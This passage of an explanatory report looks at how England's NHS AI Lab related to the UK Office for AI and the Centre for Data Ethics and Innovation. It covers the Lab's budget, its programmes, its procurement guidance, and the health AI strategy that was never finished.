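# The NHS AI Lab and UK government AI policy: its relations with the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

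## What were the NHS AI Lab, the Office for AI and the CDEI?

The NHS AI Lab was a national programme for artificial intelligence in health and care in England. The government announced it in August 2019 and promised £250 million to move AI tools safely and ethically from small trials into everyday care. Two bodies elsewhere in government already worked on AI. The Office for AI looked after AI policy across the economy, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised ministers on how to govern data and AI.

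The NHS AI Lab began inside NHSX, a joint unit of the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) and NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England. It answered to health ministers and to NHS England. The Office for AI belonged jointly to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the business department, then called BEIS, while the CDEI belonged to DCMS alone. In 2023 a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over both the Office for AI and the CDEI. No minister below the Prime Minister was ever responsible for all three bodies.

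### From the Sector Deal to the Lab

The Office for AI and the CDEI grew out of industrial policy. According to the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), ministers and the British AI community agreed an AI Sector Deal in April 2018, worth nearly £1 billion and meant to strengthen the country's position in developing AI. The deal followed from the Industrial Strategy of 2017.

The Office for AI was a coordinating office with no special responsibility for health. According to a footnote in the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), its early job was to oversee the Sector Deal, encourage "responsible and innovative uptake" of AI, and make recommendations on data, skills and adoption.

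The CDEI took slightly longer to set up. The Chancellor first announced it in the autumn 2017 Budget, according to Inside Global Tech's *The UK Government's Response to Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). Ministers consulted on the plan in June 2018, and in November they published their response and named the board, with Roger Taylor as chair. The Centre's three functions were to look ahead for risks, opportunities and gaps in regulation, to set out good practice, and to advise the government on where it needed to act. Its first two commissions were on the use of data to shape what people see online and on bias in algorithmic decisions, neither of them specifically about medicine.

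Some respondents were nevertheless concerned with health. DHSC, the Health Research Authority and the National Data Guardian, who advocates for patients on the use of their records, all replied to the consultation. A significant number of respondents wanted the CDEI to write clearer guidelines on sharing public sector data, so that the NHS and other bodies could make better use of their data. A few had serious reservations and doubted that the public would be willing to share theirs.

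Respondents also complained that the field was already crowded, and urged the Centre to explain how its role differed from those of the Office for AI and the AI Council. The UK government agreed and told the CDEI to publish a strategy by spring 2019 explaining how it would work with both. Nine months after this response, the health side of government announced its own body, the NHS AI Lab.

The AI Council, set up in 2019 under the Sector Deal, was a committee of independent experts from industry, universities and the public sector. It met quarterly to advise the Office for AI, which also served as its secretariat. Its most consequential work was probably the *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, which made 16 recommendations. The central one was that the government should write a national AI strategy, which it did within the year.

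The Lab came last, in August 2019, under the health secretary Matt Hancock. In the post introducing it, NHSX (2019) wrote that most medical AI was at best a proof of concept, working on a small scale in tightly controlled settings. NHSX and its partner the Accelerated Access Collaborative, a body that helps new treatments and devices reach patients sooner, had proposed the Lab as a remedy. They wanted to prioritise tools that would free up staff time, and planned for a network of clinicians, patient groups, regulators, academics and data ethicists to oversee the work. They also expected the Lab to support collaboration across government, though the post does not mention the Office for AI or the CDEI by name.

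The NHS AI Lab was announced in 2019, but DHSC's project records give its formal start as 1 July 2020, which is why some official accounts date it to 2019 and others to 2020.

### The CDEI's legal status

The CDEI never received the statutory footing that ministers had planned. An Act of Parliament would have set the Centre's functions in law, so that a later minister could not redirect or close it by administrative decision. In its June 2018 consultation, the government said it would seek this "as soon as possible" and called the step critical to the Centre's independence and authority. By November, the government planned to wait until the Centre had completed an initial phase. Until then, the Centre would be an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants, and its chair would have to agree the annual work programme with the Secretary of State. In partial compensation,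 ministers promised to respond to its substantive recommendations within six months and to lay its annual report before Parliament.

The plan lapsed three years later. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), the minister for media and data, John Whittingdale, called the Centre's status as an expert committee "adequate" and said the government was not planning to change it "at this time". He also withdrew the separate reporting to Parliament. He explained that the CDEI's primary role would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice, working with partner organisations on particular uses. This reason is coherent, since a delivery team inside a department needs statutory independence less than a watchdog does. But the 2018 consultation had promised independence, and Parliament passed no later Act to provide it.

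### Remits and powers

| Body | Parent department | Remit | Budget | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | BEIS and DCMS jointly; DSIT from 2023 | AI policy and uptake across the UK economy; the Sector Deal, then the National AI Strategy | No separate figure known; the Sector Deal as a whole was worth nearly £1 billion | Strategy, coordination, recommendations; no legal powers |
| CDEI | DCMS; DSIT from 2023 | Trustworthy use of data and AI in all sectors | No figure known; respondents in 2018 thought its set-up budget modest | Advice, guidance, governance frameworks, pilot projects; no legal powers |
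| AI Council | None of its own; the Office for AI was its secretariat | Independent expert advice on AI policy | Not known | Advice only |
| NHS AI Lab | DHSC and NHS England, at first through NHSX | Safe, ethical and effective adoption of AI in health and social care, mainly in England | £250 million announced; later figures run from £139 million to £185.5 million | Grants, image data, prototypes, guidance, money for regulators' projects; no legal powers |

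None of these bodies could make binding rules. Respondents to the 2018 consultation had generally agreed that the CDEI should not become a regulator, and *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) still described the Centre's output as tools, guidance, governance frameworks and standards. The Lab had somewhat more leverage, because it had funding to award and because NHSX required any company that wanted to work with the NHS through it to follow a code of conduct for data-driven technology. The code was a condition of doing business, not a law. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, held legal authority over AI as a medical device.

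### What the Lab did

DHSC's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)* (2024), the contract for the Lab's evaluation, describes the Lab as the centre of expertise for AI in both the department and NHS England. It lists three objectives: to speed up the deployment of the most promising technologies, align AI in health and care more strategically, and produce the evidence and procedures that would remove barriers to adoption. The Lab's work fell into five programmes.

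- The AI in Health and Care Award paid for the development and testing of AI products. According to NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations*, it ran from 2020 to 2024 and had four phases, from early design and feasibility work up to deployment at several sites.
- The imaging programme gathered medical scans for developers to use and tried to make it easier for hospitals to buy good imaging tools. In its first year it collected more than 38,000 images from 20 NHS trusts for a national database of COVID-19 chest scans, as NHS England's *2020-21* records.
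- The regulation programme funded projects by the health regulators, so that developers and buyers could find out which rules applied to them. One aim was a joined-up service for advice and approvals.
- The AI Ethics Initiative funded research and practical trials, with a focus on the risk that AI might worsen health inequalities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was an early partner, as was the Health Foundation, a charity.
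- Skunkworks ran short projects that took an idea as far as a first prototype. It had completed 20 of them when it closed in 2022.

The Award was much the largest of the five and had the most developed system for evaluating results. NHS England commissioned independent evaluations of the 13 most mature products from its first two rounds, covering eight areas including safety, accuracy, value and fit with the hospital. The findings were meant for NICE, which judges whether treatments are effective and worth their cost, and for the committee that advises on national screening. Only two of the 13 evaluations were designs for randomised trials. Most of the rest compared sites before and after they adopted the technology, partly because some hospitals already had it and suppliers kept updating their software.

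The ethics and regulation programmes were closest to the work of the CDEI and the Office for AI, and they had far less funding.

### How much money the Lab had

Three figures circulate for the Lab's budget: £250 million, £170 million and £143.5 million. Official records add at least three more.

Ministers announced £250 million for the Lab in August 2019, but that plan does not appear to have lasted long. Major-projects data published by DHSC (2021) put the programme's whole-life cost at £185.5 million as of March 2021, with a note that costs "remain as planned". The National AI Strategy of September 2021 still counted £250 million for the Lab among the government's investments in AI.

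The department then acknowledged a reduction. In data for March 2024, DHSC (2025) gave a whole-life cost of £160 million and attributed the lower baseline to a re-prioritisation of departmental funding at the Spending Review, the process in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. NHS England gave a still lower total in May 2024, when it told reporters that DHSC had cut the budget to £139 million, including £14.5 million for 2024/25, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024).

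The other two well-known figures come from accounts of the Lab's independent evaluation, which a team at the University of Edinburgh carried out in 2024. The evaluators Cresswell and Williams (2026) put the funding at £143.5 million in *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, a news item about the same evaluation, gives the Lab's initial funding as £170 million. Press reports also differ. Computer Weekly called the £143.5 million an "initial outlay", which is hard to reconcile with an announcement of £250 million, while Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025) used the announced £250 million.

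No source reconciles all of these figures. NHS England's 2024 account comes closest because it connects the first figure to a later one, but it omits the £185.5 million and £160 million stages and does not explain the £170 million. The figures may differ partly because they count different things. DHSC's whole-life costs can include non-government money, for instance, and for the Award alone the department distinguished £102 million already invested from £123 million committed. The most reasonable reading is that the Lab was promised £250 million but actually had roughly £140 million to £160 million. The £170 million is still unexplained, so it is best not to rely on it.

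On the lower totals, the Lab was in financial terms mostly a grant scheme with a modest policy team attached. NHS England's £139 million included £113 million for the Award, or about four fifths. That left roughly £26 million for imaging, ethics, regulation, Skunkworks and everything else over the life of the programme.

### England and the United Kingdom

Health is devolved, so the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, and neither NHS England nor DHSC can tell those services which technology to adopt. The National AI Strategy, by contrast, covered the whole United Kingdom, with the stated aim that every nation and region should benefit from AI. For health, the government turned to the Lab, whose main remit was England. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent mixed-methods evaluation of the NHS AI Lab* describes its subject as the AI Lab "in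 England".

Official language often blurred the difference between England and the UK. NHSX presented the Lab as an investment in the future of both the UK and the NHS, and DHSC wanted it to help make the UK a world leader. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that products with Award funding had reached 40% of acute hospital trusts in England and hundreds of primary care networks "across the United Kingdom". Primary care networks are groups of GP practices under NHS England's contract, so "across the United Kingdom" is probably loose wording and weak evidence that the products reached beyond England.

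The boundary was firmer for some of the Lab's work than for the rest. A published guide or ethics study can be as useful in Cardiff as in Leeds, and the MHRA, one of the regulators the Lab worked with, has responsibilities across the UK. Getting a product into hospitals, however, depended on English trusts and budgets. The CDEI faced the same problem from the start. In 2018 ministers told it to consider the whole UK and to set out how it would work with the devolved administrations.

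## How did the Lab work with the Office for AI and the CDEI?

The Lab worked with both bodies, but more closely with the Office for AI than the CDEI. One official from the Office for AI advised on the Lab's health AI strategy, and another helped with its guide for hospitals buying AI, which drew on the Office for AI's own procurement advice. NHSX said in 2019 that it wanted to work closely with the CDEI too. The two had some contact after that, but they do not appear to have published anything together, and they did most of their work on ethics separately.

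The best evidence of cooperation would be a jointly published tool, but the Lab seems to have produced none with the Office for AI or the CDEI. A seat on an advisory group is weaker evidence, though it still suggests that people talked. Borrowed guidance is even weaker, because officials can copy a document without meeting its authors. A stated wish to cooperate shows only an intention, and parallel work on the same subject may involve no coordination.

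The Lab does not seem to have had a formal agreement with either body. NHS England later signed one with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team of technical experts in central government. Under that agreement, the team would look for places where technology could support the health service, according to NHS Networks' *Charter to support the use of AI in the NHS*.

### A seat on the strategy group

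The Lab took advice from a working group while drafting the health AI strategy. NHS AI Lab's *The National Strategy for AI in Health and Social Care* lists ten members, including Nick Swanson, deputy head for strategy, adoption and regulation at the Office for AI. The other nine came from health and social care, including NHSX itself, hospital trusts, the body that trained NHS staff, a London borough's care services and the homecare trade association. Swanson was therefore the member best placed to explain how the health strategy should fit with the national AI strategy, which his office wrote.

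The group's job was to advise. The list is good evidence that the Office for AI had input into the health strategy, but it does not show what Swanson recommended or whether the Lab changed anything as a result.

### From the procurement guidelines to the buyer's guide

The Office for AI and NHSX developed their advice on buying AI over much the same period. The Office for AI issued draft guidelines for the public sector in September 2019. NHSX published a short buyer's checklist for health AI in May 2020, early in the pandemic, when suppliers were approaching hospitals with AI products. The Office for AI published its final guidelines in June, and in November NHSX replaced its checklist with a much fuller buyer's guide.

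The final version, the UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), set out ten considerations for central government departments. The Office for AI wrote it with the World Economic Forum, the Government Digital Service and the government's commercial teams. Other public bodies, such as hospital trusts, could also follow it, but the Office for AI referred buyers who needed advice on a particular sector to NHSX's checklist. It also suggested that project teams might consult the CDEI.

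*A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care* (Joshi and Cushnan, 2020) cited the Office for AI in turn. The guide is organised around ten questions, and the one about fair procurement includes six points taken from the Office for AI. Buyers should focus on the problem rather than a particular solution, involve people from several disciplines, decide in advance whether to share data with bidders, acknowledge the known limits of that data, count ethics when scoring bids, and require the supplier to pass on knowledge and training. None of these points is specific to health. When the Office for AI's draft appeared, *Office of AI publishes procurement guidelines* (Say, 2019) said the public sector was already familiar with the advice to focus on the outcome rather than the product.

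Joshi and Cushnan's additions were mostly clinical. They explained how to read a supplier's claims about accuracy, starting with the trade-off between sensitivity (the share of ill patients a tool correctly flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The right balance depends on whether a missed diagnosis or a false alarm does more harm, and this can change from one stage of care to the next.

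They also wanted buyers to compare a tool with current practice. One hospital trust had planned to use a lung nodule detection model in meetings of senior cancer specialists. The model added little there because several experts had already reviewed each case. It was far more useful in screening a broader group of patients, where the clinicians reading the images were not chest specialists.

Other additions concerned medical device rules, evidence standards from NICE, and the NHS's interest in its own data. A hospital that sends data back to a supplier may be helping to create intellectual property, so Joshi and Cushnan urged hospitals to seek advice early. They also warned that accepting a free product under a contract still counts as procurement.

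In 2020 NHSX largely wrote its own advice on clinical performance, but for ethics it relied heavily on general advice from the centre of government. It took four tests from guidance by the Government Digital Service and the Office for AI: a project should be ethically permissible, fair, worthy of public trust and justifiable. It added the seven principles of DCMS's Data Ethics Framework and a stakeholder impact assessment (a review of whom a project could affect) from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science.

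The guide is probably the best documented case of cooperation between the Lab and the Office for AI, although the Office's procurement advice fills only six bullet points in a document of more than 70 pages. The acknowledgements name roughly 40 people, including Stefan Janusz of the Office for AI and Natalia Domagala of DCMS, but nobody is listed under the CDEI's name. The guide has also lasted. The UK Government added a page for it to the central government website in January 2025 (*A buyer's guide to AI in health and care*, 2025), and NHS England last edited its own page for the guide that June.

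### What followed from the promise to work with the CDEI

When the Lab launched in August 2019, NHSX admitted that it did not have all the answers on AI in healthcare. ITPro's *NHSX's £250m AI Lab to develop 'practical' frontline treatments* reports that NHSX wanted to work closely on the fair and accountable use of data with the CDEI and the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes trustworthy uses of data.

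NHSX's main policy report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (Joshi and Morley, 2019), followed in October. It recommends the Open Data Institute's "Data Ethics Canvas" to developers but does not appear to mention the CDEI. It mentions the Office for AI once, in a sentence about making the UK a world leader. NHSX worked with the think tank Future Advocacy on the section about explaining algorithms.

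The omission is surprising given the report's findings. Joshi and Morley's contributors mapped the regulation of health AI through 40 interviews and three workshops, and concluded that no regulator directly oversaw the quality of the data used to train algorithms, which left nobody responsible for preventing bias. Finding such gaps was part of the CDEI's job, and it was already reviewing bias in algorithms.

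However, there were personal links. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who also sat on the CDEI's board, was one of the six people who wrote the section on ethics and regulation. Sana Khareghani, who headed the Office for AI, is listed in the acknowledgements. The list is long and doesn't give employers or explain what each person contributed, so it could include CDEI staff too.

The strongest evidence of contact with the CDEI is from 2020, when NHSX's chief executive, Matthew Gould, convened a round table of regulators on AI. The list of names in NHSX's *Regulating AI in Health and care* includes Roger Taylor, the CDEI's chair, and Indra Joshi, who ran the Lab as NHSX's director of AI. This is evidence of a shared meeting, but it does not show that the Lab and the CDEI worked on a project together.

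For its *AI Barometer*, published in June 2020, the CDEI asked over 100 experts to judge the opportunities and risks of AI in five sectors, including health and social care. They compared risks two at a time, choosing the more likely or more harmful one, and then discussed the rankings in workshops. In health, the notable risks included medical misinformation, biased algorithms, and wider health inequalities caused by poor data and unequal access to the technology. The experts also thought undervaluing public data was a far greater risk in healthcare than in any other sector.

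The Lab later funded work on several of these problems, but this is weak evidence of influence, because NHSX had written about bias eight months earlier in its own report.

The CDEI's review of bias in algorithmic decision-making, published in November 2020, concentrated on recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. It did not lead the CDEI and NHSX to work more closely together. Leaving health to NHSX may have been sensible, but there is no sign that the two bodies agreed to divide the work.

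The health strategy's working group had no member from the CDEI, but the Lab and the CDEI may still have been in contact. A list of ten advisers would not record meetings between officials or comments on a draft, and the Lab also invited views on the strategy through an online hub open to all.

### Two programmes on ethics

The Lab said its AI Ethics Initiative would work with universities, charities and other public bodies. NHS AI Lab's *The AI Ethics Initiative* lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Health Foundation, Health Education England and the Oxford Internet Institute as the initiative's main partners, but not the CDEI.

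The Lab and the Health Foundation funded four projects, worth £1.4 million in total, on racial and ethnic inequalities in health. The projects began in October 2021 and ran for two years.

- A team at the University of Westminster studied whether a chatbot could encourage people from minority ethnic communities to take up screening for sexually transmitted infections.
- Researchers at Loughborough University used AI to investigate what contributes to harm in maternity care among mothers from different ethnic groups.
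- A group led from St George's and Moorfields Eye Hospital tested whether AI that detects diabetic eye disease works equally well across the population.
- University Hospitals Birmingham led STANDING Together, an international effort to agree standards for the diversity of health datasets.

These projects needed patients, clinical records or medical expertise, so a general policy unit could hardly have run them. The Oxford Internet Institute's work was closer to the CDEI's field, since its findings also matter outside hospitals. The institute's researchers examined leading methods for making image-reading AI fairer and found that the methods evened out results by "levelling down", which reduced performance even for the most disadvantaged groups.

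Meanwhile the CDEI was working on AI assurance in general. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 listed three actions separately: the CDEI would publish a roadmap for AI assurance, the UK government would work towards a cross-government standard on algorithmic transparency, and the Lab would begin consulting on its health strategy. The Central Digital and Data Office, which led on digital matters for government, developed the transparency standard with help from the CDEI. The standard gives public bodies a common format for publishing what an algorithmic tool does and how they use it.

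The overlap was clearest in assurance. NHSX had announced in 2019 that the Lab would inspect algorithms for safety and fairness, and slides by the research company Ipsos (2022) list guidance on "ethical assurance for AI in health" among the Ethics Initiative's aims. Access to data, another shared subject, was one of the CDEI's three priorities for 2021/22, while the Lab was holding a public dialogue on who should decide about access to NHS scans. The 14 people overseeing that dialogue included people from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British Medical Association and the campaign group medConfidential, but nobody from the CDEI.

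### What one developer would have faced

The Lab commissioned an algorithmic impact assessment from the Ada Lovelace Institute for cases such as a company requesting images from the NHS's national COVID-19 chest database to build software that spots pneumonia on X-rays. The trade publication DataIQ lists seven steps in the assessment. The developer first reflects on the system's possible effects, and staff filter the applications. Patients and the public then take part in workshops, and the developer draws the results together. The decision on access follows, then publication of the assessment and, later, a revised version.

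The timing is the most useful part of the design, because patients can raise objections before the company has trained its model, when changes are still fairly easy to make.

| Stage | Tool | Compulsory for the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the NHS through the Lab | Code of conduct for data-driven technology | Yes, as a condition of working with the Lab; it was not law |
| Applying for scans | Algorithmic impact assessment | Only as part of the trial for access to national imaging data |
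| Applying for scans | Data protection impact assessment | A legal duty on the organisation in charge of the data, if patients could be identified |
| Building and testing | Audits and other methods in the CDEI's assurance roadmap | No |
| Selling to a hospital | Buyer's guide, with its stakeholder impact assessment | No; it advises the hospital |
| Use in a hospital | Algorithmic transparency standard | No; the public body using the tool completes the record |

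Separate medical device law would apply before the company could put its product on the market.

The two tools with the strongest links to central government would therefore have had little direct effect on this company. The assurance roadmap was a plan for developing a market in checking services, so it contained nothing for an applicant to complete. In 2024 ministers made the transparency standard mandatory for central government departments, which do not include hospital trusts. The health service has made some use of the standard. A team at NHS England coordinated a published record for software that moderates ratings and reviews, a very different task from reading X-rays.

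### Were separate health tools worth having?

There is a good case for guidance specific to health. Health data carries a duty of confidentiality on top of data protection law, and the people deciding on access to scans need to know about the particular images and patients involved, which general guidance could not have told them. The CDEI's experts found that bias shows up in complex ways in health, and the Office for AI advised buyers to consult guidance for their sector. The algorithmic impact assessment also had a practical advantage over most ethics guidance, because the NHS held scans that developers wanted and could make them complete the assessment before getting access.

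The burden fell mainly on developers and hospitals, who had to find out which documents applied to them. Our X-ray company could have faced three impact assessments with overlapping questions about harm and fairness before its first sale. Many developers were struggling before most of these tools existed. In a 2019 survey that Joshi and Morley reported, almost a third of respondents were not following the code of conduct or were unsure whether they were, mainly because they had not known about it. Only about half had sought ethical approval at the start of development.

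The Health Foundation later heard similar complaints from more than 50 senior people in the NHS, universities and industry. They broadly agreed that weak coordination between national bodies was holding back AI in the health service. Their criticism covered the whole system, so it cannot show how much of the problem came from the Lab and the CDEI.

Some of this duplication looks avoidable. On procurement, the Office for AI and NHSX each kept their own document and referred readers to the other's, which took almost no effort. The Lab and the CDEI could have done the same for assurance, with the CDEI describing the general methods and the Lab explaining which methods the NHS would accept from a company asking for NHS scans.

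## What did the 2021 and 2022 strategies ask of the Lab, and was it done?

The National AI Strategy of 2021 asked the Lab to write a long-term strategy for AI in health and social care. The Lab shared a draft but does not appear to have published a final version. The 2022 data strategy, *Data Saves Lives*, gave the Lab smaller tasks. The Lab completed the largest, meeting a funding target for the AI Award, well ahead of time.

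### The health commitment in the National AI Strategy

The National AI Strategy has a short section on health, which mostly describes work the Lab was already doing. The new commitment was a health AI strategy. The Lab was to begin engagement on a draft within three months, by December 2021, and the government expected the health strategy to launch in early 2022. It would build on the Lab's achievements so far and set the direction for AI in health and care up to 2030.

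It is unclear what was due in early 2022. The health section describes engagement on a draft in 2021, followed by a launch, but the commitment in the list of actions a few pages later is to "launch a draft" strategy. Under that wording, the Lab could have met the deadline with a consultation document. The health section is probably the better guide, because the strategy was meant to set the direction until 2030, which a draft could hardly have done.

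The Lab was responsible for this action, while the Office for AI was responsible for delivering the National AI Strategy as a whole and monitoring progress. The AI Council would help hold the government to account. This was normal for a plan that covered many departments, and the Ministry of Defence was due to publish its own AI strategy on the same three-month timetable. But the Office for AI had no authority over NHSX or its budget, so if the Lab fell behind, the Office could do little except ask about the delay and report it.

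### What became of the draft

The NHS AI Lab planned three phases of background research. Staff would study what was already happening in digital health, talk to the people who would use AI or be affected by it, and then explore how the technology might develop.

For the first phase, NHSX reviewed strategies from other sectors and earlier digital programmes in Britain and abroad. NHSX's *Understanding the digital health landscape* identified seven factors behind a successful programme: engagement, infrastructure, mindset, workforce, leadership, governance and evidence. Much of this would apply to any large IT project, but the point about infrastructure was more specific to health and care, where some organisations still relied heavily on paper while others could use AI to sort their waiting lists. A national plan that ignored this difference could worsen existing inequalities. NHSX also surveyed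 the public about AI.

The Lab's staff knew that a national strategy was coming. The reading list in NHS England's *AI strategy resources* includes the AI Council's roadmap and the announcement that the government would publish a national AI strategy later that year. This list and the Office for AI's seat on the working group suggest that officials intended from an early stage for the two strategies to fit together.

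The NHS AI Lab then put its draft on its online hub and asked health and care leaders for feedback. It therefore carried out the first half of the commitment. Its announcement is undated, though, so the draft may have missed the December deadline.

The health AI strategy does not appear in the public record after this. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Data saves lives* (2022), published in June, a few months after the planned launch, has a section on AI that covers the Lab's work at length but does not mention the strategy.

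The AI Action Plan, which the UK government published in July 2022 as its first progress report on the National AI Strategy, also omits the health AI strategy, giving neither a progress update nor a new date for it. The plan does cover most of the other three-month actions, reporting that the Ministry of Defence had published its AI strategy and the CDEI its assurance roadmap. It also gives a new date for the delayed white paper on AI regulation, which had been due in early 2022 and was now expected towards the end of the year.

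The plan listed other health work, including £1.4 million for research on racial and ethnic inequalities, a report on algorithmic impact assessments and another on health workers' confidence in AI. All three came from the Lab's programmes, but the entries credit DHSC, and the Lab's name appears only in the ministers' foreword. The plan gave no information about the Lab's main commitment. Ministers promised to update the plan every year, but its UK government web page shows no update since the day of publication.

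No minister or official seems to have explained what happened. NHS England absorbed NHSX in early 2022, just when the strategy was due, and DHSC later reduced the Lab's budget. *A mixed methods formative evaluation of the United Kingdom National Health Service* (Cresswell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found that shifting objectives and limited capacity had hindered the Lab in general. Any of these could plausibly have stopped work on the strategy, but nobody has publicly connected them to it.

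### Did the NHS need its own AI strategy?

Two years later, the Health Foundation was still asking for a strategy for AI in the NHS. It studied the main parties' manifestos before the July 2024 general election and was concerned to find no concrete strategy in them, according to Digital Health's *No strategy for AI being adopted in the NHS, says Health Foundation* (2024). The Health Foundation's *Priorities for an AI in health care strategy* (2024) gives the full argument and draws on talks with more than 50 senior people. They blamed weak coordination and the lack of an overarching strategy for holding back progress.

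Health innovation belongs to both health policy and industrial strategy, and the Foundation thinks industrial strategy often takes priority. It argues that officials then concentrate on developing new products and pay far less attention to whether hospitals have the systems and skills to use them. A few leading hospitals try out a tool, but the rest have no clear route to adopting it, and the gap between them grows.

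The Health Foundation also wanted someone to choose priorities. It thought that diagnosis and drug discovery had attracted most of the attention, while administrative uses could bring benefits sooner and with less clinical risk. It gave the example of a tool from Imperial College London and its partner hospital trust that summarises patients' written feedback. The tool can analyse 6,000 comments in 15 minutes, which would take a member of staff four days.

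The Lab did some work on administration through its Skunkworks team, which was only a small part of the Lab's work. Skunkworks commissioned the company Foundry4 to study where automation could help hospitals, and Kettering General Hospital worked with Foundry4 to automate its daily COVID-19 report. The Department of Health and Social Care estimated that this would save over 4,400 staff hours a year.

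The Health Foundation accepts that there are good reasons to make AI policy across sectors. The UK government's National AI Strategy argued that AI is a general purpose technology and that countries compete for the same people, data, computing power and finance. A health department cannot change visa rules, and it makes little sense for each ministry to settle questions of liability or bias from scratch.

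But this is an argument for having a national strategy, which the government had. It does not show that the health strategy was unnecessary. In September 2021 the government planned to have both, and the health strategy was supposed to deal with problems that the national one could not, such as how to get a tool from one hospital to the next.

A better defence is that a strategy launched in early 2022 would have come out months before ChatGPT and might have needed rewriting within a year or two. The Health Foundation answered that a strategy should be flexible and that uncertainty about future technology was no reason to wait. The Foundation had funded research jointly with the Lab and supported the Imperial tool, so it was not a completely detached critic. Its case for coordination still seems strong, but it is less clear how much a strategy would have achieved without extra money for hospitals'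 basic IT, which the Foundation itself considered inadequate.

### Data Saves Lives and the loss of trust

The other strategy covered health data in general, but it mattered to the Lab because developers need patient data to train and test AI. The UK Government published a draft in June 2021. Much of the section on research was about removing obstacles for researchers, who had to deal with several organisations with different approval processes and different readings of the law. Some could not get data they had good reason to use.

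That summer the government lost much public trust over a related plan, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, which would have changed how the NHS collected data from GP practices. The old system of ad hoc collections was expensive, and both the National Audit Office and a parliamentary committee had criticised it. But the government had not explained the new system properly, and more people began to opt out of sharing their data. Ministers then set conditions they would have to meet before collection could start.

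In the final strategy, the Department of Health and Social Care admitted that it had "made a mistake" and had not listened well enough. It also pointed out that data quality could suffer as more people opted out. This is a particular problem for AI, because a model trained on incomplete records may work badly for the people missing from them.

The final version opens with a chapter on public trust and promises a "data pact" setting out what the public can expect. It also renames the draft's section "Sharing data for research" to "Encouraging the use of data for research". In the passage on the Lab's chest imaging database, the draft described the Lab working with more hospitals "to share data", which the final version changes to "to access data".

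The change of wording reflected a change of policy, which owed a lot to Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher at the University of Oxford. The health secretary had asked him for a rapid review of how to use health data for research more efficiently and safely. The government hoped to act on the findings by the end of 2021, but the review only came out in April 2022. Goldacre recommended that researchers work in trusted research environments, which are secure platforms that hold the data, and that analysts publish their code so that others could check and reuse it. The health secretary, Sajid Javid, accepted the recommendations in full.

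### What secure data environments changed for AI developers

Under the older approach, an approved researcher could receive a copy of a dataset, and the NHS had limited means of seeing what happened to it. In a secure data environment, of which trusted research environments are one type, the data stays on a controlled platform and the researcher works on it there. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted these platforms to become the standard way of using NHS data for research, and published 11 draft guidelines based on a framework from the Office for National Statistics.

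In September 2021 the UK government reported that the Lab's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database held more than 40,000 X-ray, CT and MRI images from over 13,000 patients at 21 NHS trusts, and that 13 projects had used it to research new AI tools. By June 2022 the Department of Health and Social Care put the total at over 82,000 images from more than 28,000 patients in England, Scotland and Wales. The growth in patients is harder to judge, because the government's June 2021 draft had already given a figure of over 20,000, three months before the lower number. The two documents may count different groups of patients.

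Take again the company that wants to train pneumonia software on these scans. Under the draft guidelines, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. The people running the platform verify the company's researchers and publish who is using the data and why.
2. They remove identifying details from the scans, to a degree that suits the data and the project.
3. The company asks to bring in its software, and the platform's staff assess it first.
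4. The researchers train the model on the platform, which records what they do.
5. Staff check whatever the company wants to take away, presumably including the trained model.

The last step is harder for AI than for ordinary statistics. A reviewer can see fairly easily whether a table of averages identifies anyone, but a trained model has a very large number of internal values and can retain traces of individual records. The company would also depend on the platform's computing power, which matters when the data consists of large images. It could link the scans with other data only inside an accredited environment. The guidelines also called for open working and support for code-sharing, which may not appeal to a firm whose code is its main asset.

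In return, developers could hope for one clear set of rules, and patients would have better protection against leaks. The strategy's entry on the database gives no date or method for moving it to the new model. A secure platform also could not show whether the finished software would work equally well for all patients. The Lab's trial of algorithmic impact assessments was meant to raise that question before a company got access.

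The Department of Health and Social Care also cited the CDEI in this part of the strategy, but only as the source of a list of technologies that protect privacy. One is federated analytics, in which analysts send a calculation to several databases and receive only the results.

### The Lab's record on its commitments

The table leaves out the commitments on regulation.

| Commitment | Source | Deadline | Outcome |
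|---|---|---|---|
| Begin engagement on a draft health AI strategy | National AI Strategy | December 2021 | Done, but the date is unclear |
| Launch the health AI strategy | National AI Strategy | Early 2022 | No final version appears to exist |
| Expand the chest imaging database | Draft of Data Saves Lives, repeated in the final text | None | Grew from over 40,000 images to over 82,000 by June 2022; later growth unclear |
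| Make up to £100 million available through the AI Award | Data Saves Lives | December 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
| Report on research into AI and the health of ethnic minorities | Data Saves Lives | March 2024 | Unclear; at least one of the four projects produced standards |

The Award exceeded its final target of "up to £100 million" but fell short of the £140 million over three years in the UK Government's earlier draft. In February 2023 the health minister Will Quince said that the Lab had provided more than £100 million to 77 technologies, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2023). By May the figures were £123 million and 86 technologies, according to another minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. Exceeding the final target was less of an achievement than it looks, because "up to" set a ceiling and the Lab could have spent much less and still kept its promise.

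The commitment on ethnic inequalities was for the AI Ethics Initiative to report on the four projects it had funded with the Health Foundation. It is unclear whether a joint report appeared. One project, STANDING Together, produced standards for documenting and using health datasets, with contributors from 58 countries. However, the Health Foundation noted in 2024 that such guidance was voluntary and that the NHS had no systematic way of implementing it.

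### Was over half of Data Saves Lives delivered in a year?

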